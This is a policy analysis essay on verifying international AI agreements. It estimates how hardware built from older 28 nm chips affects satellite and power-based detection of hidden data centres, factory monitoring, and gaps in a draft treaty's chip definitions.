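*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. It classes satellite images as a less robust supplement to whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These sources work better when more people know about a project, and using old chips requires more people. Workers would have to assemble 21.5 million TPU cards for the reference target, and hundreds of technicians would then replace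 broken ones full-time.

### Observers see power, not computing

Both sources give their detection limits in H100e, but cooling equipment and power lines show only how much power a facility uses. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100e with 10 MW because an H100 and its share of a server draw about 1 kW. Old chips drawing 10 MW need as much cooling as H100s drawing 10 MW, but do far less computing.

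| IT power of the site | Modern chips | First TPU | TPUv3 rebuilt at 28 nm | Tesla M40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 H100e | 19,000 | 10,000 | 1,900 |
| 10 MW | 10,000 H100e | 1,900 | 1,000 | 190 |
| 1 MW | 1,000 H100e | 190 | 100 | 19 |

The TPU column assumes that the builder provides power and cooling for each server's rated maximum. If the builder provided only for what the servers draw when busy, 10 MW would support about 4,200 H100e. So if 10 MW is the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, the smallest detectable amount of computing falls from 10,000 H100e to between 190 and 4,200, depending on the chip. A site with 10,000 H100e of rebuilt TPUv3s would need 100 MW, a size that both sources describe as hard to hide.

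An analyst who found such a site but didn't know which chips it held would probably overestimate its computing capacity. Even among modern chips, capacity per megawatt depends heavily on the type. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100e on 237 MW at present and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which is 4.5 times the computing capacity for 1.7 times the power. An analyst who assumed that a 290 MW site held H100s would estimate its capacity at 290,000 H100e. If the chips were rebuilt TPUv3s, the true figure would be 29,000.

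The next table applies the conversion to the targets from earlier sections. The training rows use the rebuilt TPUv3 for 28 nm and the H100 for modern chips.

| Target | IT power with 28 nm chips | IT power with modern chips |
|---|---|---|
| One million H100e | 5,300–10,000 MW | 810–1,270 MW |
| Training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days | 290 MW | 44 MW |
| The same run in two years | 40 MW | 6 MW |
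| Run of 5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days | 15 MW | 2 MW |
| Run of 10^24 operations in 100 days | 3 MW | 0.4 MW |

The reference target would draw at least 5 GW if built from 28 nm chips, which is 500 times the 10 MW limit, and about 1 GW, or 100 times the limit, with modern ones. Either version would be large enough for satellites to find, even if they could only detect sites of several hundred megawatts.

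For a training run, the choice of chip can decide whether satellites are likely to find the site. The two-year run of 10^26 operations needs 6 MW with H100s, which is below the detection limit, but 40 MW with 28 nm chips, about the size of Huawei's first building at Horinger. The run of 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, also moves from below the limit to just above it.

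Better algorithms will erode the searchers' advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount of computing at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point", and they expect detection to reach that point before the other parts of an agreement do. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the 100-day run would shrink from 290 MW to 10 MW in just under two years. If it falls threefold a year, this would take about three years. With H100s, the same run would reach 10 MW in about ten months at the faster rate or 16 months at the slower one. Old chips therefore keep a training run visible for roughly one to two years longer than modern chips do.

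A single copy of a finished model, running on 125 TPUs, would draw 12 kW, far too little for satellites or electricity records to pick out. A load of 100 kW would not stand out either, because millions of American businesses have similar demand. A thousand separate copies would draw 12 MW, which is close to the limit of detection. A million simultaneous conversations would exceed that limit even if each copy handled a thousand of them. If each conversation had its own copy, the facility would be as conspicuous as the reference target.

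### Cryptocurrency mines and smelters

A large, steady demand for electricity doesn't prove that a site runs AI. Most buildings use more power by day than by night, but cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories run around the clock, as data centres do. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW.

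This objection is weak at the scale of the reference target. A million H100e of rebuilt TPUv3s would need about as much power as all 137 mines combined. Aluminium smelting takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, so even one of the very few smelters that make a million tonnes a year draws only about 1.6 GW. The power lines would also be obvious. The draft agreement notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve smelters and desalination plants.

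The objection is serious between about 10 and 300 MW, where most of the training runs fall, because a 40 MW or 290 MW cluster would be an unremarkable size for a cryptocurrency mine. Its electricity use would mark it as a site worth checking, but somebody would still have to inspect it.

The list needn't be very long, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Adding the mines and heavy industry might bring the total to several thousand. Inspectors could visit that many in a year or two if governments let them in, and the draft agreement suggests sending them to every aluminium smelter. They would recognise a data centre as soon as they stepped inside, but they would have to look at the chips because a hall of mining machines also has racks and fans.

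At around 1 MW, the list of possible sites becomes unmanageable. There could be between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of at least that size, plus hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores with similar power demand.

How much a searcher can find depends on its access. Any country with satellites can look for cooling towers without permission, but it would need help from utilities to get electricity records and the host state's consent to carry out inspections. A treaty organisation with both the records and the right to inspect would have a good chance of finding a 40 MW training cluster. A rival government with only satellite images might find the building but not know what was in it.

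### Finding the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to detect, and that improvements in distributed training will let many data centres work as one, so the size of any single building will be less informative. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and few companies can make them.

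The last of these reasons doesn't hold at 28 nm. The draft agreement describes factory monitoring as feasible partly because only two or three plants probably support the TSMC process behind most AI chips. But TSMC, UMC, SMIC and several other companies make 28 nm chips, mostly for ordinary products. This makes 28 nm chips harder to trace during manufacture than modern ones, although they are easier to find once they are running.

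Existing records of who owns AI chips would be of little help in finding such a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect that more work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced, which sets a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound covers only chips sold by known suppliers, so it would not include chips made at 28 nm to a state's own design.

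A new factory would be difficult to build unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such factories would be larger and easier to detect than the data centres they supply. Measured by electricity use, the factory would be larger only for small targets. At 700 kWh a wafer, a modest 28 nm factory producing 5,000 wafers a month would draw about 5 MW. In 32 months it could make all the TPUs for the reference target, which would need a thousand times as much power as the factory. The 7,000 wafers for the 100-day training run would take about six weeks to make and would supply a 290 MW cluster. The factory would use more power than the data centre if the target were running a single model, because one wafer yields enough TPUs to hold it.

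The factory would be easier to find through its purchases and hiring. Even at 28 nm, it needs lithography equipment that only a few firms can supply, along with blank wafers, specialised materials and engineers who know the process. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking the machines as well as the chips.

AI chip production at an existing factory would be harder to notice, because inspectors would already know about the site and nothing there would have to change. They would have to find out what it was making. UMC's Fab 12A produces about a million wafers a year. Matching the reference target would take 15% of that with first-generation TPUs, or 23% with rebuilt TPUv3s, enough for a customer or an auditor to notice. But the 100-day training run would take 7,000 wafers, or 0.7% of annual output, and the two-year run would take 960, or less than 0.1%. Inspectors would have to account for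 nearly every wafer to be sure that none had gone to AI.

They would also have to know what was on the wafers. The draft agreement cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants and could weigh or sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to hold a missile. It notes that chips are more complicated because their function isn't apparent from the outside. Today's AI chips are distinguished by large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. The first TPU has only the matrix circuits. An inspector could recognise its grid of multipliers in the design files or under a microscope, but may have thousands of different chips to check at a big foundry.

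Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include tracking chip production in some form, but only three include inspecting the factories.

Inspectors looking for chips that can train models would do better to track memory than wafers. The rebuilt TPUv3s for the 100-day run would need about 7.5 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which very few companies can make or join to processors in large quantities. The draft agreement would monitor both steps, so an inspector who missed the wafers could still catch the order for memory. This wouldn't work for the first TPU, which uses ordinary memory, but that chip can't train models.

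### The draft treaty's 28 nm line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines advanced computer chips as those made on processes "at least as advanced as the 28 nanometer process node", and AI chips as a subset of these. The definition therefore covers the first TPU, the M40 and any new AI accelerator made at 28 nm. Under American law, by contrast, a 28 nm chip is a legacy chip.

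The treaty's definition of AI chips leaves out AI accelerators made at 40 nm, 65 nm or older. Its rules on monitoring factories and tracking new chips apply only to AI chips, so a factory could produce 40 nm accelerators without coming under them. But the ban on training runs above 10^24 operations applies regardless of the hardware, and the rule that large clusters must be in monitored facilities seems to cover any networked chips with enough capacity.

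28 nm is not a natural technical cutoff. If energy per operation scales with feature size, a 40 nm chip would use only about 40% more power than a 28 nm one, so the 100-day training run would need around 410 MW instead of 290 MW. At 65 nm it would need about 670 MW and 6 to 14 times as many wafers as at 28 nm. A builder who used these older nodes would avoid inspections at the factory but would have a bigger data centre to hide, so exempting them from those inspections does little harm for large targets.

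The treaty's memory limit matters more for clusters that run finished models, which are small enough to escape detection anyway. The treaty would allow groups of chips outside monitored facilities as long as they stay within 16 H100e of computing capacity and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. An H100 cluster reaches both limits at 16 chips. Old cards have a lot of memory for their speed, so they reach the memory limit first. It takes 344 of Google's first TPUs to equal 16 H100e but only 160 to fill 1,280 gigabytes. For the M40, 107 cards exceed the memory limit, while the treaty's formula for computing capacity allows more than a thousand.

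The 125 TPUs that can just hold a trillion-parameter model have 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so they would be legal without monitoring. The 250 that serve a thousand conversations at once have 2,000 gigabytes and would be legal only if monitored. That difference would be hard to enforce, since the larger group draws only 24 kW. The treaty's drafters expect even the limit of 16 H100e to be challenging to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower limit would be less feasible.

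Moving the threshold to older nodes would close the gap in factory monitoring, but it would also extend it to many more factories that make chips for cars and appliances. The scope could already be wide at 28 nm, because the treaty would monitor any plant "producing or potentially producing AI chips", and every 28 nm logic factory could potentially produce a TPU.
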